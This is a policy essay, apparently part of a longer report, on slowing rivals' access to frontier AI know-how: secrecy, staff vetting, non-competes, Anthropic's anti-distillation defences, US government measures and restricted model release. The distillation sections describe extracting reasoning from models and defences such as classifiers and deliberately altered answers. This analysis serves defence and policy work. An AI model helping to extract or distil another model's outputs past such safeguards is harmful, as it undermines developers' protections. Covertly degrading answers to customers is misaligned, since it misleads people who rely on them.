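Compartmentalizing information can protect details better than ideas. Secrecy can't protect an idea that competitors already know, such as that long reasoning traces help, but they may still not know which settings keep a training run stable. ByteDance and its partners filled the gaps in DeepSeek's RL recipe in about two months, which suggests that hiding such details delays a strong competitor by months at most, though it might delay a weak one for much longer.

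The strictest compartments would also interfere with the work they protect. RAND points out that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several fields, which level 5 would largely prevent. Brundage adds that when fewer people can see a problem, it may take longer to solve. The need-to-know sharing in level 2 avoids most of these problems.

Staff vetting also ranges from basic screening, which is inexpensive, to government security clearances. Requiring a clearance for everyone at the leading American companies would exclude many foreign citizens whose work the companies depend on, and Brundage considers it unworkable. It could also send those researchers to the competitors it was meant to hold back. Vetting does little to stop honest employees from talking too freely, a problem that training addresses more directly.

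A non-compete agreement stops an employee from joining a competitor for a fixed period. If methods improve threefold a year, a researcher who waits a year before changing jobs brings knowledge that is on average a factor of three out of date. The delay could remove most of the value of a specific secret, but much less of the value of the person's general skill at running experiments. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most such agreements. Strict terms would also have made it harder for former OpenAI staff to found Anthropic, so they would prevent some new companies that might have taken safety more seriously.

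### Making outputs harder to distil

Anthropic has published the most information about protecting outputs. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the company trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-Bench Verified. A student trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 of the test's 500 problems. Hiding the traces therefore helps, but a rival can still train a good programming model on summaries.

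Anthropic has since stopped customers with new API accounts from editing the conversation history for its latest models, prevented older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones, and added a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It also now charges for blocked requests and has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after the activity began. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these methods cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent.

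Even a cut of that size may leave enough data for training. If it had applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges from May to July, 1.5 million to 15 million would have remained, compared with the 800,000 examples used to train the models distilled from R1. The remaining exchanges might contain less useful reasoning, but a developer that chooses its questions carefully might lose much less than 90% of the benefit.

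The defences also required some developers to change their software, and they cost Anthropic what it calls meaningful revenue, because distillers pay for the trillions of tokens they use. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. Anthropic has asked other companies to adopt similar defences, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies take three immediate actions. The first is to detect and act on suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use. The second is to alter answers subtly when a company suspects distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. The third is to share information among model developers, cloud companies and resellers, because one company may see only a small part of a campaign.

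Detecting distillation and sharing information about it look more promising than altering answers. In laboratory tests, student models that adapted to altered answers recovered most of the performance they had lost, and distillers that check the quality of their data would probably notice the change. Mistakenly altering an honest customer's answers would also do more harm than openly refusing the request, because a refused customer can complain or use another service, but one who receives a deliberately worse answer may rely on it.

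### Government measures against distillation

The US government's first general policy on distillation was a memorandum that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed on 23 April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes its four commitments: to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties. According to Asia Times, Kratsios also wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". This is a more modest claim than the agencies' later description of distillation as the core of Chinese development.

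Competitors had been cautious about sharing information because they were unsure what competition law allowed. Just Security argues that narrow sharing of security information would probably be legal, and recommends official guidance like a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. Such guidance would be cheap and would help with the advisory's third action.

The day before the memorandum, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, and would require it to publish a list of them. The government could then impose sanctions on the companies or add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. It would also have to assess how much each company depends on distillation,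 which could be as useful as the penalties because the public evidence does not settle that question.

Sanctions could also harm American companies. Cloud providers would have to check their customers more carefully, and products built on Chinese open weights, such as Cursor's Composer models, might face legal problems. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

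In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to set up partnerships with companies to secure advanced AI, including against distillation. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff, protecting data centres and testing defences. RAND thinks companies may need this kind of help to reach levels 4 and 5, but participation is voluntary.

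In October, members of both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance might help smaller providers that cannot develop their own defences, but it would help Anthropic less because it already has some.

The strongest recent rule restricts compute instead. From 19 November, data centres abroad need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) had argued that the April memorandum needed chip policy alongside it. Restricting compute can limit what a rival does with know-how from any channel, including what has already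 leaked. But the rule has been in force for less than three weeks, and its effect depends on whether officials can find out who is using each data centre.

### Limiting who can use a model

A developer can also protect a model's outputs by restricting who can use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

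Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on 9 June. Until then, distillers had gone about two months with no ordinary way to buy answers from such a model. That delay is useful because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind. Defenders could also use the time to repair software, as Delaney and Acharya had proposed.

The delay costs the developer sales, and people outside the selected group go without a useful tool. It can also be unfair, since the developer decides whose software gets protection first. Limiting release protects only against distillation. An unreleased model may be a better target for theft, because its weights would put a thief at the frontier instead of months behind it.

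Restricting a model also means that fewer outsiders can find its faults. Delaney and Acharya suggest that developers tell the government about their most capable internal models and their security plans, and that CAISI test such models earlier in development. This would give officials some of the information they need without giving a rival access to the model, although independent researchers would still have to wait for access.
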